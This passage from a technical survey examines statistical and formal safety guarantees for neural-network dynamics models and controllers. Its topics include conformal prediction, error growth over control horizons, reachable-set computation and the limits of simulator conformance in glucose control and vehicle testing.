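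### Conformal prediction for learned dynamics

*Conformal prediction* (unrelated to conformance) starts with a trained model and some runs that were not used to train it. The engineer calculates the model's error on each run and ranks the errors. With 99 runs, the error on a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is at least 90%. This holds for any model, including a ReLU network, and for systems that behave randomly.

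Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, built a method on this called ReCORS. It trains two neural networks together, a dynamics model and a *policy*, which is a fixed rule that chooses the control input from the current state. During training, it repeatedly collects new runs with the latest policy, so the dynamics model learns from states that this policy visits. It then checks the policy:

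1. Record 1,000 runs of the system under the policy. For each run, predict all later states from the starting state alone.
2. From the prediction errors, compute a limit for each step, so that a new run stays within all of them with at least 90% probability.
3. Predict runs from 2,000 new starting states. A starting state passes if no predicted state, plus or minus its error limit, touches the unsafe region.
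4. Convert the share of starting states that pass into a lower limit on the probability that the policy stays safe.

The simplest way to do step 2 is to divide the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the time steps. With 1,000 runs this works for at most 100 time steps, because with more, each would need over 99.9% coverage, which 1,000 runs can't establish. The alternative is to rank whole runs by their largest weighted error. Ma and colleagues used 100 runs to choose the weights and the other 900 for the ranking. In most tests the two methods gave nearly the same result.

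For step 4, their theorem gives a safety probability of at least

(s − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95,

where s is the share of starting states that pass, 0.030 allows for having tested only 2,000 of them, and 0.95 is the confidence in that allowance. Even if all 2,000 pass, the result is only 83%. The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every individual starting state, while conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. There is a simple way around this. A run can become unsafe only if its starting state would fail the check or its error exceeds the limits, so the two failure rates can be added. If every tested state passes, they come to about 3% and 10%, which gives a safety probability of roughly 87% without the extra assumption.

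Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other ways of training safe policies on seven simulated tasks. For a cart that balances a pole, ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On the drone tasks, some of the other policies had guarantees as long as those of ReCORS, but only because they had learned to keep the drones almost still.

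### Comparing the guarantees

| | ConfID | ReCORS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any given model that is smooth enough | A neural network trained with the policy |
| What the runs determine | The size of each source of uncertainty | An error limit for each step |
| Control inputs | Planned inputs from the same distribution as the recorded ones | Those of one fixed policy |
| Result | Probability that the model accounts for a new run | Probability that the policy stays safe for a set number of steps |

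The two methods use closely related statistics. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) derived split conformal prediction, the version described here, from scenario optimization. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) later showed that ranking errors amounts to solving a scenario program with one unknown, in which the engineer discards the largest errors.

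The main practical difference is how the result depends on the particular runs collected. Conformal prediction usually guarantees coverage on average across calibration sets, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this alone doesn't ensure good coverage from the one set an engineer has. For independent runs without tied scores, the coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 99 runs and a 90% target, it typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another. An engineer can use the same distribution to turn the average guarantee into one that holds with a stated confidence, like ConfID's second bound, but this takes more runs.

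Neither method is necessary if the model and its sets are already fixed. The engineer can instead use the *holdout method*, which means collecting fresh runs, counting how many leave the sets, and calculating the highest failure rate consistent with that count. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares this method with conformal prediction on the reachable sets of an oscillator, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. With 1,500 runs, the average upper bound on the failure rate was 2.3% for the holdout method and 2.8% for conformal prediction. Conformal prediction did worse because the engineer has to fix its target failure rate before seeing the data, and using the observed number of failures instead requires a correction.

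Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a finished model and scenario optimization when the same data must also determine the sets. That seems right for most learned dynamics models, and the holdout calculation is easy to check by hand. If about 13,800 fresh runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below one in a thousand with 99.9999% confidence.

### A new controller changes the data

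All these guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Using the model can break this assumption, because a new controller applies different inputs and takes the system to different states.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the guarantee fails completely. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the control input u. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it. Some glucose networks also get the sign of an effect wrong, predicting that insulin raises glucose.

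Suppose every recorded run used the constant input u = −0.3 for two units of time. The true x then rises, so every run is safe. The model's error is 0.3(2 + x), and its largest value stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs. The engineer then designs a controller that keeps x above 0 according to the model, with a safety margin of 1.34 for the model's error. When x is between 0 and 1, this controller applies an input of 1.34 − 0.5x, which is always positive. In the model this input pushes x up, but in the true system it pushes x down. Every run becomes unsafe, and the model's error exceeds 1.34 in each one. The 90% bound was correct for the recorded runs, but it does not cover positive inputs because none of those runs used one.

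A pointwise tolerance would have exposed the problem if the region D included the inputs the new controller uses, but a statistical guarantee permits some failures. If ConfID's sets miss 2% of runs with random inputs, a planner's search could select inputs from that 2% much more often. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold when operating conditions change.

Other people can add to the shift. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a vehicle plans around other road users, and a conformal bound makes it more cautious. The others react to its new behaviour, so the recordings used to compute the bound go out of date. External conditions can also change, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density and visibility as examples.

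### Ways to deal with the shift

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller in small steps and record new runs after each one. The next controller's margin must be at least the error bound from the current runs plus an allowance for how much the error could grow when the controller changes. This allowance is proportional to the difference between the two controllers, so small steps keep it small.

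In a test on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles, the goal was to keep the model's error within the margin in 90% of runs. With a margin calculated once from the first recordings, the error stayed within it in only 66.8% of runs. Recalculating the margin after each change, without an allowance, raised this to 87.2%, and adding the allowance raised it to 99.8%. The robot avoided the obstacles in every run with all three margins, so an invalid error bound doesn't always lead to an accident. On a pendulum, even the margin calculated once worked well.

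The size of the allowance is a problem because it grows exponentially with the length of the run and depends on the Lipschitz constants of the true system, which recorded runs can only estimate. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the statistical approach was meant to avoid, although only for the change from one controller to the next.

Another option is to give more weight to recorded runs that resemble what the new controller will do. The weights require the probability of each run under both controllers, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the difficulty of calculating such quantities in high dimensions a major practical obstacle. Weighting also can't make up for missing data. In the example with x, no recorded run had a positive input, so no choice of weights would have revealed the error.

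Robust versions of conformal prediction instead require the engineer to know how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Adaptive versions adjust the error limit during operation as errors occur, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that they generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

The most direct solution is to finish the controller first and then test it together with the system, as ReCORS does. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) does this without a learned dynamics model, by running a neural policy in a simulator from random starting states with random disturbances. The method adds any run that violates a safety limit to the training scenarios, retrains the policy and tests it on new runs. Once enough runs pass without a violation, they bound the policy's failure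 rate at a stated confidence, and the method gradually enlarges the region of starting states. For a quadrotor, the final region was 224 times as large as one certified mathematically. But the bound applies only to that policy and to the distribution of starting states and disturbances used in the test, so any later change to the controller requires new runs.

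## How does a one-step tolerance carry over to a control horizon?

A tolerance of ε limits the gap between the network and the simulator after one step, but a predictive controller looks many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the network. From the second step on, the network starts from a slightly wrong state, so the gap combines the old gap, carried forward, with a new error of up to ε.

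### How the gap grows

Let x_k be the reference's state after k steps, x̂_k the network's prediction, and e_k the distance between them. Both models start from the same state and receive the same inputs. One step later, the difference between them is

x̂ₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₁ = [f(x̂ₖ, uₖ) − f(xₖ, uₖ)] + [f(xₖ, uₖ) − M(xₖ, uₖ)].

The first bracket compares the network with itself at two states, so it is at most L·e_k, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state. The second bracket is at most ε. Therefore

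eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

Starting from zero, the successive bounds are ε, ε(1 + L), ε(1 + L + L²) and so on. After k steps,

eₖ ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), or kε if L = 1.

For L above 1 the bound grows exponentially. For L below 1 it never exceeds ε/(1 − L).

In the car example, ε is 0.05625 m/s and 50 steps take five seconds. With L = 1, the gap is at most 2.8 m/s. With L = 1.1, the bound would be about 65 m/s, more than twice the car's speed range. The car network has L = 0.985, which gives a bound of 1.99 m/s, and the gap can get that large. For example, if the car starts at 7.5 m/s and the command stays at 0.5625 m/s², M predicts a constant speed, while the network predicts that the car will slow to 5.51 m/s.

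The errors add up here because they all have the same sign. Random disturbances partly cancel, so for L = 1 the high-probability bound in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) grows only with the square root of the number of steps. This kind of bound doesn't apply to a network's error, which is the same every time the system returns to the same state.

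The derivation also works with the reference's Lipschitz constant in place of the network's. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the network's constant, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) uses the reference's. For a closed simulator, the network's constant is the better choice because only it has a sound bound. Extending a proven ε to many steps then requires no further assumption about how fast the simulator's output can change.

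A constant of 1.1 is plausible. Suppose both car models also track position, adding 0.1v at each step. A gap of 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed can then become a position gap of 1.1 m, so L is 1.1 in the maximum norm, and the formula allows a position gap of about 65 m after 50 steps. But the actual position gap is a tenth of the sum of the earlier speed gaps, so it is at most 5.5 m. The formula is loose because it uses the same growth factor for every direction.

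### When does the bound hold?

The tolerance applies only inside the certified region D, and the derivation uses it at the reference's states, which the controller doesn't compute. But each reference state is within the bound on e_k of the corresponding predicted state, so if every predicted state is at least that far inside D, the reference stays in D too. A plan in which the car reaches 29 m/s after 50 steps fails this check because the reference could be at 30.99 m/s, outside the certified range.

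Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation*, add that the Lipschitz constant must hold at every state either trajectory visits. A soft constraint doesn't ensure this, because it only penalises the planner for leaving the region. For a benchmark with two state variables, they sum the absolute partial derivatives in each row of the Jacobian and get a constant of 0.85. With disturbances of up to 0.1 per step, the prediction error then cannot exceed 0.67.

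The right constant also depends on where the inputs come from. If both models receive the same planned inputs, it is the constant of the system without feedback. Liu, Ma and Chen show that this remains true when a controller computes the inputs from the real state, as long as the prediction uses the same inputs. But if each model computes inputs from its own state, as in a test of a fixed control policy, the right constant is that of the closed loop.

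The policy a = 0.5625 − 2(v − 7.5) steers the car towards 7.5 m/s. Under this policy, a 1 m/s change in speed changes the network's next speed by at most 0.785 m/s, so the gap never exceeds 0.05625/(1 − 0.785), or about 0.26 m/s, however long the horizon. With a gain of 20 instead of 2, the controller would overcorrect and this factor of 0.785 would rise above 1, so the gap could grow with the horizon.

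*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop by L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f is the model's Lipschitz constant in state and input together and L_π is the policy's. For the car, this gives about 3.3 instead of 0.785. This general bound is sound, but it also covers feedback that pushes the state the wrong way, so it can never show that feedback helps.

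They also use the recursion to check the tolerance. If the planned and actual trajectories end up farther apart than the bound allows, the model must have exceeded its tolerance at some step. In the car example, a gap of more than 1.99 m/s after 50 identical commands would show that either the claimed tolerance was false or the car had left D.

Replanning resets the gap between the predicted and actual state to the measurement error at every step. The controller still needs a bound on that gap for the whole plan, because it must check that a safe continuation exists before it acts. This is essential for insulin delivery, because a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

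### The tolerance as a disturbance

The standard way to use ε in control is to plan with the covering model described earlier, which is the network plus a disturbance of up to ε at every step. An engineer computes the reachable set of this disturbed network and designs a controller that keeps the set inside D and away from unsafe states. M is then safe under the same controller, because each of its runs inside D is also a run of the disturbed network.

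Abate and colleagues prove this for continuous time. They point out that a failed check doesn't show that M is unsafe, because the disturbed network may have unsafe runs that M doesn't. If M itself includes a disturbance of up to δ, the network's disturbance has to cover ε + δ. Their proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, and they verified models with infinitely steep slopes, which the established tool Flow\* could not handle.

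In the simplest implementation, the controller plans with the undisturbed network and moves every safety limit inward by the bound on e_k, without computing reachable sets. For a car that must stay below 25 m/s, the planned speed may be at most 24.94 m/s after one step and 23.0 m/s after 50. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) describes this method. It also describes a variant that ignores the growth of the error and keeps the same margin at every step, so that the planner can find a solution more often.

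Engineers can treat a learned *controller* in the same way. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a slow predictive controller and allows an error of 0.05 in its output. The original controller already tolerates bounded disturbances, so its guarantees can still hold despite an error of that size. However, the certificate relies on a Lipschitz constant for the original controller, which is estimated from slopes at 10,000 points and is not a sound bound.

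### Feedback that pulls trajectories together

The policy for the car kept the gap small because it drew nearby trajectories towards each other. *Contraction theory* extends this idea to systems with many states. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) uses it to bound how far a robot can stray from a plan made with a learned model. The earlier planner by Knuth and colleagues needed at least as many controls as state variables. The new method works with two controls for both a quadrotor with six states and a simulated rope with 22.

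A quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, so a correction may not reduce the ordinary distance to the plan straight away. The method therefore trains a second network to supply a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance that varies with the state and in which the distance does shrink steadily, at some rate λ. Let r be the distance from the plan in this metric and d the size of the model error. Then

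dr/dt ≤ −λr + s_max·d,

where s_max is the most by which the metric stretches ordinary distances. The two terms balance at r = s_max·d/λ. In ordinary distance, the error then stays below (s_max/s_min)·d/λ, where s_min is the least by which the metric stretches distances. This is the continuous-time counterpart of ε/(1 − L).

The model error d is not constant, however. Chou and colleagues bound it separately at each point with the sampling inequality, using a Lipschitz constant L_e for the error. A robot that strays from its plan may also move away from the training data, where the model can be worse. This lowers the effective contraction rate to

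λ − L_e·(s_max/s_min).

For the car and the quadrotor, the second term has an extra factor because the feedback also moves the inputs away from those in the data.

With the published constants for the quadrotor, the effective rate is about −0.06, so the error bound keeps growing slowly instead of levelling off. For the rope, the rate is about 0.02, but the bound would level off no lower than 0.5, while the planner allows an error of only 0.105. Both guarantees therefore hold only if the plans end soon enough. They are also probabilistic, because the method estimates each constant from samples with a target confidence of 97.5%.

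The bounds held in simulation. The planner computes a tube around each plan, the region where the robot should stay, and keeps the tube inside a trusted domain near the training data. Chou and colleagues compared the planner with versions that used a single error bound everywhere or ignored the trusted domain. The table shows how often the robot left its tube.

| Error bound used | Plans stay in trusted domain? | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
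|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

With the largest training error as the error bound, the planner found no plan for the quadrotor. For the rope, the real error exceeded this bound in six of ten trials. The method is slow, with average planning times ranging from one minute for the quadrotor to nine minutes for the rope.

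### Reachable sets fast enough for planning

Computing reachable sets step by step adds looseness of its own. Most tools enclose the set in a simple shape after each step and start the next step from that shape, including the parts that no run can reach. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) describes how this *wrapping effect* compounds over long horizons. For example, suppose a system turns a square by 45 degrees at every step without enlarging it. An upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. After 50 steps of boxing and turning, the sides are more than 33 million times too long. *ReachLipBnB* reduces the effect with boxes rotated to align with the directions in which sample trajectories spread.

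Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach represents each set as a centre, a linear term and a small leftover interval. The linear term records how errors in different variables are related, which a plain box would discard. For a neural model, the tool bounds the network between two parallel linear functions, so the next set has the same form. In their tests, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as applying the standard CROWN bounds across all time steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger.

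The largest example is a group of six simulated quadrotors with spring-like forces between them, with 72 states and 18 inputs. A single graphics card computed the reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds. The position sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs, which itself underestimates the true set. For a ten-joint arm with 40 states, the computation took 0.05 seconds, but the set for the position of the arm's tip was almost twice as wide as the samples in both directions. Dividing the starting set into 512 parts reduced this ratio to about 1.5 and raised the computation time to 0.39 seconds.

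Long horizons remain difficult because the sets grow relative to the sampled volume. For a learned quadrotor model in discrete time, the ratio of set volume to sampled volume rose from 1.3 to 1.9 when the horizon became five times as long. For a neural controller in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, even excluding the 42% of runs in which the set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinitely large sets to 24%.

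The reachable-set computation is differentiable, so training can also penalise large sets. This gave much tighter sets with only a slight loss of accuracy. A planner that used these networks and penalised plans with large or unsafe sets succeeded more often under large disturbances than one without reachable sets. It replanned about ten times a second on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block.

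These guarantees cover only the learned model. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated error bounds to the sets. With a certified ε, an engineer could widen the leftover interval by ε at every step, and the sets would then also enclose every run of the reference simulator that stays inside D.

### One step at a time or the whole horizon at once?

A network can also predict the state K steps ahead directly, without feeding its own predictions back in. The error at step K is then a single number, δ_K, with no growth factor. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that this moves the difficulty to training rather than removing it, because the K-step map becomes harder to learn as K grows.

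One network, trained on simulated walking and running robots, predicts many steps ahead without recursion. For a humanoid under a mostly expert controller, its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was 5.8, compared with 17.5 for a physics-based model that predicts recursively. The recursive model sometimes did better. For a running robot under random actions, its error after 200 steps was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for the network. An existing recurrent model also improved a great deal after training on long horizons, so much of the benefit seems to come from the training objective rather than from avoiding recursion. These figures are averages and do not bound the worst-case error.

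*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer rule, though only for linear systems. If the model's input includes the whole state, the one-step model has the lowest error once there is plenty of data. If part of the state is hidden and the model doesn't account for this, direct multi-step prediction can be much more accurate. Glucose forecasting resembles the second case, because active insulin is hidden.

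The number of inputs matters most for certification. A one-step certificate for the car covers two inputs, speed and acceleration. A direct 50-step predictor has 51, the starting speed and 50 accelerations, and the number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Mathiesen and colleagues avoided this growth when they certified a 50-step trajectory predictor, because their system had no control inputs and the predictor took only the two variables of the starting state. A one-step certificate also works for any horizon, whereas a certificate for a direct predictor has to cover every time at which safety matters.

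Direct certification is more attractive when L is well above 1. With L = 1.1, the error bound after 50 steps is 1,164ε, so the one-step tolerance ε has to be 1,164 times smaller than the final error the controller can accept.

### When is a tolerance too loose?

A controller that moves its safety limits inward by the forecast's error bound needs some room left between them. The normal glucose range is 110 mg/dL wide. If the error bound on an hour-ahead forecast is more than 55 mg/dL, no forecast can guarantee that glucose will be normal, and the planner has no solution.

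The recursion shows how small ε has to be. To keep the car's 50-step gap below 1 m/s, the largest possible one-step tolerances are:

| L | Largest ε (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 1.1 | 0.0009 |

The car network's worst gap of 0.05625 m/s is too large in every row, although it looked harmless for a single step.

The controller also has to be strong enough to counter the disturbance. An error of 0.05625 m/s in a tenth of a second equals an unexpected acceleration of 0.5625 m/s². To guarantee that it will hold a speed, a controller must be able to change its command by at least that much in both directions. The TurtleBot bound discussed earlier fails this test by a wide margin.

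A tolerance that is too loose for the whole region may still be useful in part of it. If ε differs from box to box, as Mathiesen and colleagues allow, a planner can prefer the boxes where it is small. Including feedback in the prediction can help even more. With the policy that brings the car's speed towards 7.5 m/s, the gap stays below 1 m/s over any horizon for tolerances up to 0.215 m/s, almost four times the network's worst gap.

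## What does agreement with a simulator say about the real patient or vehicle?

A proof of conformance compares a network with a simulator, but the controller acts on a patient or a car. Let P(x, u) be the physical system's next state, and suppose that the simulator M is never more than δ away from it. The triangle inequality then gives

‖f(x, u) − P(x, u)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, u) − M(x, u)‖ + ‖M(x, u) − P(x, u)‖ ≤ ε + δ.

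The network's error on the real system is at most its gap to the simulator, ε, plus the simulator's own error, δ. Verification can supply ε, but δ has to come from measurements. δ also has to cover variation in the real system, because a car or patient can respond differently to the same recorded state and input, depending on factors such as tyre temperature or stress.

The sum is never smaller than δ, the bound for the simulator, so conformance can't give a network a better worst-case guarantee in the real world than the simulator has. An engineer might still prefer the network because it runs faster or is more accurate on most inputs.

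### When the simulator is wrong

The same inequality also gives a lower limit on the network's error:

‖f(x, u) − P(x, u)‖ ≥ ‖M(x, u) − P(x, u)‖ − ε.

Wherever the simulator is wrong by more than ε, a conformant network must be wrong by at least the difference.

In M, the car delivers all the acceleration the controller commands. Suppose the real car delivers only 70% of it. At a command of 3 m/s², M overestimates the next speed by 0.09 m/s. A network trained on recordings of the car could learn the shortfall, because the command is one of its inputs. But if the network's predictions have to stay within 0.06 m/s of M's, they will be wrong by at least 0.03 m/s at that command, however much data it is trained on. For commands up to 2 m/s², M's error is at most 0.06 m/s, so the network can predict the correct speed and stay within the tolerance.

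For the learned model to be free to match the real system everywhere, the allowed disagreement with the simulator, ε, must be at least as large as the simulator's worst error, δ. The guaranteed bound on the model's error, ε + δ, is then at least twice the simulator's own. As a better compromise, an engineer could vary the tolerance over the region, making ε small where the simulator is reliable and larger elsewhere. For example, the constrained car and glucose models of Sridhar and colleagues used crude references that were reliable mainly for a few basic facts, such as a resting car staying at rest.

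Unlike requiring a network to match a simulator, requiring it to obey a law that is true of the real patient never rules out the correct forecast. For example, if more insulin never raises a real patient's glucose, the correct forecast already obeys that law.

### What the glucose simulator covers

The UVA/Padova simulator, which several of the glucose studies used, is a detailed model of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It simulates the movement of glucose through the blood and tissues, insulin from under the skin to the blood and liver, and food through the stomach and gut. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, it has 13 differential equations and describes each virtual patient with 36 physiological parameters. Its 300 virtual patients are divided equally among adults, adolescents and children.

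In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including automated dosing algorithms. Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, shows that simulation replaced animal testing, with clinical trials still to follow. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, state that the acceptance covered only single-meal scenarios, for both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor. Users could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because a virtual patient's parameters stayed the same all day.

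The agency accepted the simulator for testing treatments. That acceptance doesn't extend to a network that agrees with the simulator or to a controller that uses the network.

The developers first based the virtual patients on data from adults without diabetes, the only group for which reliable distributions of the model's parameters existed in 2008. They kept the variation between individuals from those data and changed some of the averages, for example by raising the amount of glucose the liver releases. They assumed a higher sensitivity to insulin for children and a lower one for adolescents. In 2016, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli noted in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* that nobody had yet fitted the simulator to data from people with type 1 diabetes, although it was representative of a group in a clinical trial.

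The 2008 version of the simulator was wrong about low glucose, where errors are most dangerous. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that clinical trials of automated dosing found low glucose much more often in patients than in their virtual counterparts. A network that closely matched the simulator would have reproduced this error. Suppose a patient's glucose is about to fall to 55 mg/dL and the simulator predicts 75. A network within 5 mg/dL of the simulator must predict at least 70, the bottom of the normal range, so its prediction would give the controller no reason to reduce the insulin.

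The 2013 version added two mechanisms for low glucose. Insulin's effect on glucose uptake now strengthens as glucose falls, and the body releases glucagon in response. Dalla Man and colleagues tested the first mechanism on 32 people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose they lowered to 50 mg/dL under controlled conditions. They fitted a simpler model with the same mechanism to the readings before glucose reached 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as expected, because this model left out the body's defence against low glucose. This result is weak support for the mechanism, since overestimating insulin's effect would also have made the predictions too low.

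*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes a later validation against two sets of 24 glucose profiles from clinical studies, each covering 22 hours and two meals. Researchers gave the patients' actual insulin doses to the 100 virtual adults, selected the virtual adults whose results were closest to the patients', and compared the time each group spent at high and low glucose. This tests whether the virtual population contains people who resemble the real ones. It doesn't bound the error in forecasting a particular person's glucose, which is the δ required for the error sum.

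The simulator leaves out some effects. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version corrected this by varying insulin sensitivity over the day. The simulator also does not model physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out, although exercise can lower glucose long after it ends. A missing effect is harder to deal with than an inaccurate one because, if exercise is not an input to the simulator, it is not a dimension of the region D either. A proof can then cover all of D and still not apply to someone who has just exercised.

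*Diabetes Technology* recommends a modest role for simulation, which is to test extreme situations and stability and to rule out controllers that work badly. It warns that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients. Checking a network's conformance to the simulator has the same role. A large gap between the two is a good reason to investigate, but a small gap doesn't show that the network is safe to use on a patient.

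### Testing models against a real car

Engineers can measure a car much more freely than a patient. UnCoVerCPS, a European research project on verifying controllers, tested how well standard vehicle equations cover the behavior of a real car. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes the tests. The models were equations rather than neural networks, so the results show how large δ can be for the kind of reference that engineers trust.

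The car, a Volkswagen Passat belonging to DLR (the German Aerospace Center), had satellite positioning and motion sensors. It automatically drove a lane change, a swerve, a double lane change and a slalom at 10 m/s. It repeated each manoeuvre five times at each of two levels of sideways acceleration, 2 and 4 m/s², which gave 40 recordings.

The model was a *bicycle model*, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. To test trace conformance, the software searched for disturbances and measurement errors, within fixed limits, that would make the model reproduce a recording. It then simulated the model with those disturbances and checked the limits again. Because of this second check, the search could use fast approximations without letting a nonconforming model pass.

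| Relation tested | Inputs to the model | Recordings covered | Disturbance to forward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Measured acceleration and steering | All 40 | Up to 0.98 m/s² |
| Trace | Requested acceleration and steering, with actuator delays | All 40 | Up to 0.2 m/s², plus 0.5 m/s² in the request |
| Reachset | Planned path, with the controller in the model | Two of the eight manoeuvre types | −0.32 to 0.78 m/s² for the lane change |

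The second row is more relevant to control, because a controller can only request an acceleration, and the result can differ from the request. In the fitted actuator model, once the delay has passed, the car delivers 64% of the sum of the request and a constant 0.32 m/s². A request of 3 m/s² therefore produces about 2.1 m/s², close to the 70% assumed in the example above.

The model covered all 40 recordings, but it was not useful for proving safety because the computed reachable sets did not converge with the disturbance limits from the trace tests. Hartung and colleagues suspect this was partly because the car's sensors and actuators performed worse than expected. They think the worst combination of these faults could probably destabilise the real car too.

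They then tried reachset conformance, which allows smaller disturbances. They replaced the model with a polynomial approximation for each manoeuvre and spent three hours per recording reducing the disturbances. They then reduced them further until the reachable sets only just contained the measurements. This worked for the lane change and the double lane change at the lower sideways acceleration. For the other six combinations, they found no conformant model because the computation kept splitting the reachable sets. The two conformant models had noticeably conservative reachable sets, and each applies to only one manoeuvre.

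An engineer who uses such a result with a network has to widen the disturbance set by ε, as with any reference that includes a disturbance. In the car example, the network's worst gap to M is equivalent to an acceleration of 0.5625 m/s². The disturbance needed to cover the real Passat in a gentle lane change reached 0.78 m/s². The cars are different, but the comparison suggests that a reference's own error can easily be as large as the tolerance being verified.

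Engineers who have recordings of the real system could also fit the disturbances to the network directly, as with the brake unit described earlier. That avoids adding two allowances. The simulator is still useful for states and inputs that nobody has recorded, although its error there is also unmeasured.

Recording enough of a system's behaviour gets harder as the system gets larger. Hartung and colleagues found that manoeuvres with more sideways acceleration needed larger error limits, and they recommend test drives that cover the car's states densely.

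### Combining models of separate parts

Engineers can reduce the testing by fitting a model to each part of the vehicle and then connecting the models. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives conditions under which the connected model covers the connected system. Its theorem applies to parts in series, parts in parallel and feedback loops, which together can describe almost any block diagram. Different teams can model the parts, using different data and kinds of model.

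Whether the theorem holds depends on how the models are connected. In the pendulum example with a third step, the covering model and the target had the same reachable sets for every fixed input, but feedback from the first output brought the model to 0 and the target to 2a or −2a. If a connected model passes single runs from one part to the next, this example contradicts the theorem. The theorem holds if the model passes on whole reachable sets and lets the value at each step vary independently of the others. The feedback input could then be a or −a regardless of the first output, and the model's final set would be {−2a, 0, 2a}, a larger set that includes the target's values.

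The approach was tested on a brake test bench by connecting two models. The first, the small neural network described earlier, predicts the brake pressure from the requested pressure. The second predicts the braking torque from the measured pressure and an uncertain friction coefficient. Connecting them is safe either way here, because the torque at each moment depends only on the pressure at that moment. The combined model enclosed all eight recorded braking runs, which included wet and corroded discs, but its sets were wider than those of a model based on known physics and fitted to the whole brake at once.

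The statistical guarantee also applies to the combined model. If all the models use n test runs, the earlier bound on expected coverage, 1 − d/(n + 1), holds with d as the total number of uncertainty bounds fitted across all the parts. The pressure network has 18 bounds and the friction model has 3, so d = 21. With eight runs, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an expected coverage of 95% would take 419 runs. The authors acknowledge that eight runs are too few for a useful guarantee. All eight also used the same requested pressure, so even many more runs of this kind would provide little evidence about other ways of braking.

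In another test, a single software change made a conformant model outdated. After engineers doubled a gain in the software that controls the pressure, the brakes responded faster, and the model failed to cover the new behaviour between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The engineers used a new recording to enlarge the uncertainty sets without repeating the original tests. Without a new recording, engineers can only enlarge the sets by judgement, with no statistical guarantee. A simulator doesn't change when a real part does, so a proof that a network stays close to a simulator would have remained valid after the update, even though the real brakes' behaviour had diverged from both.

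### Checking the model during operation

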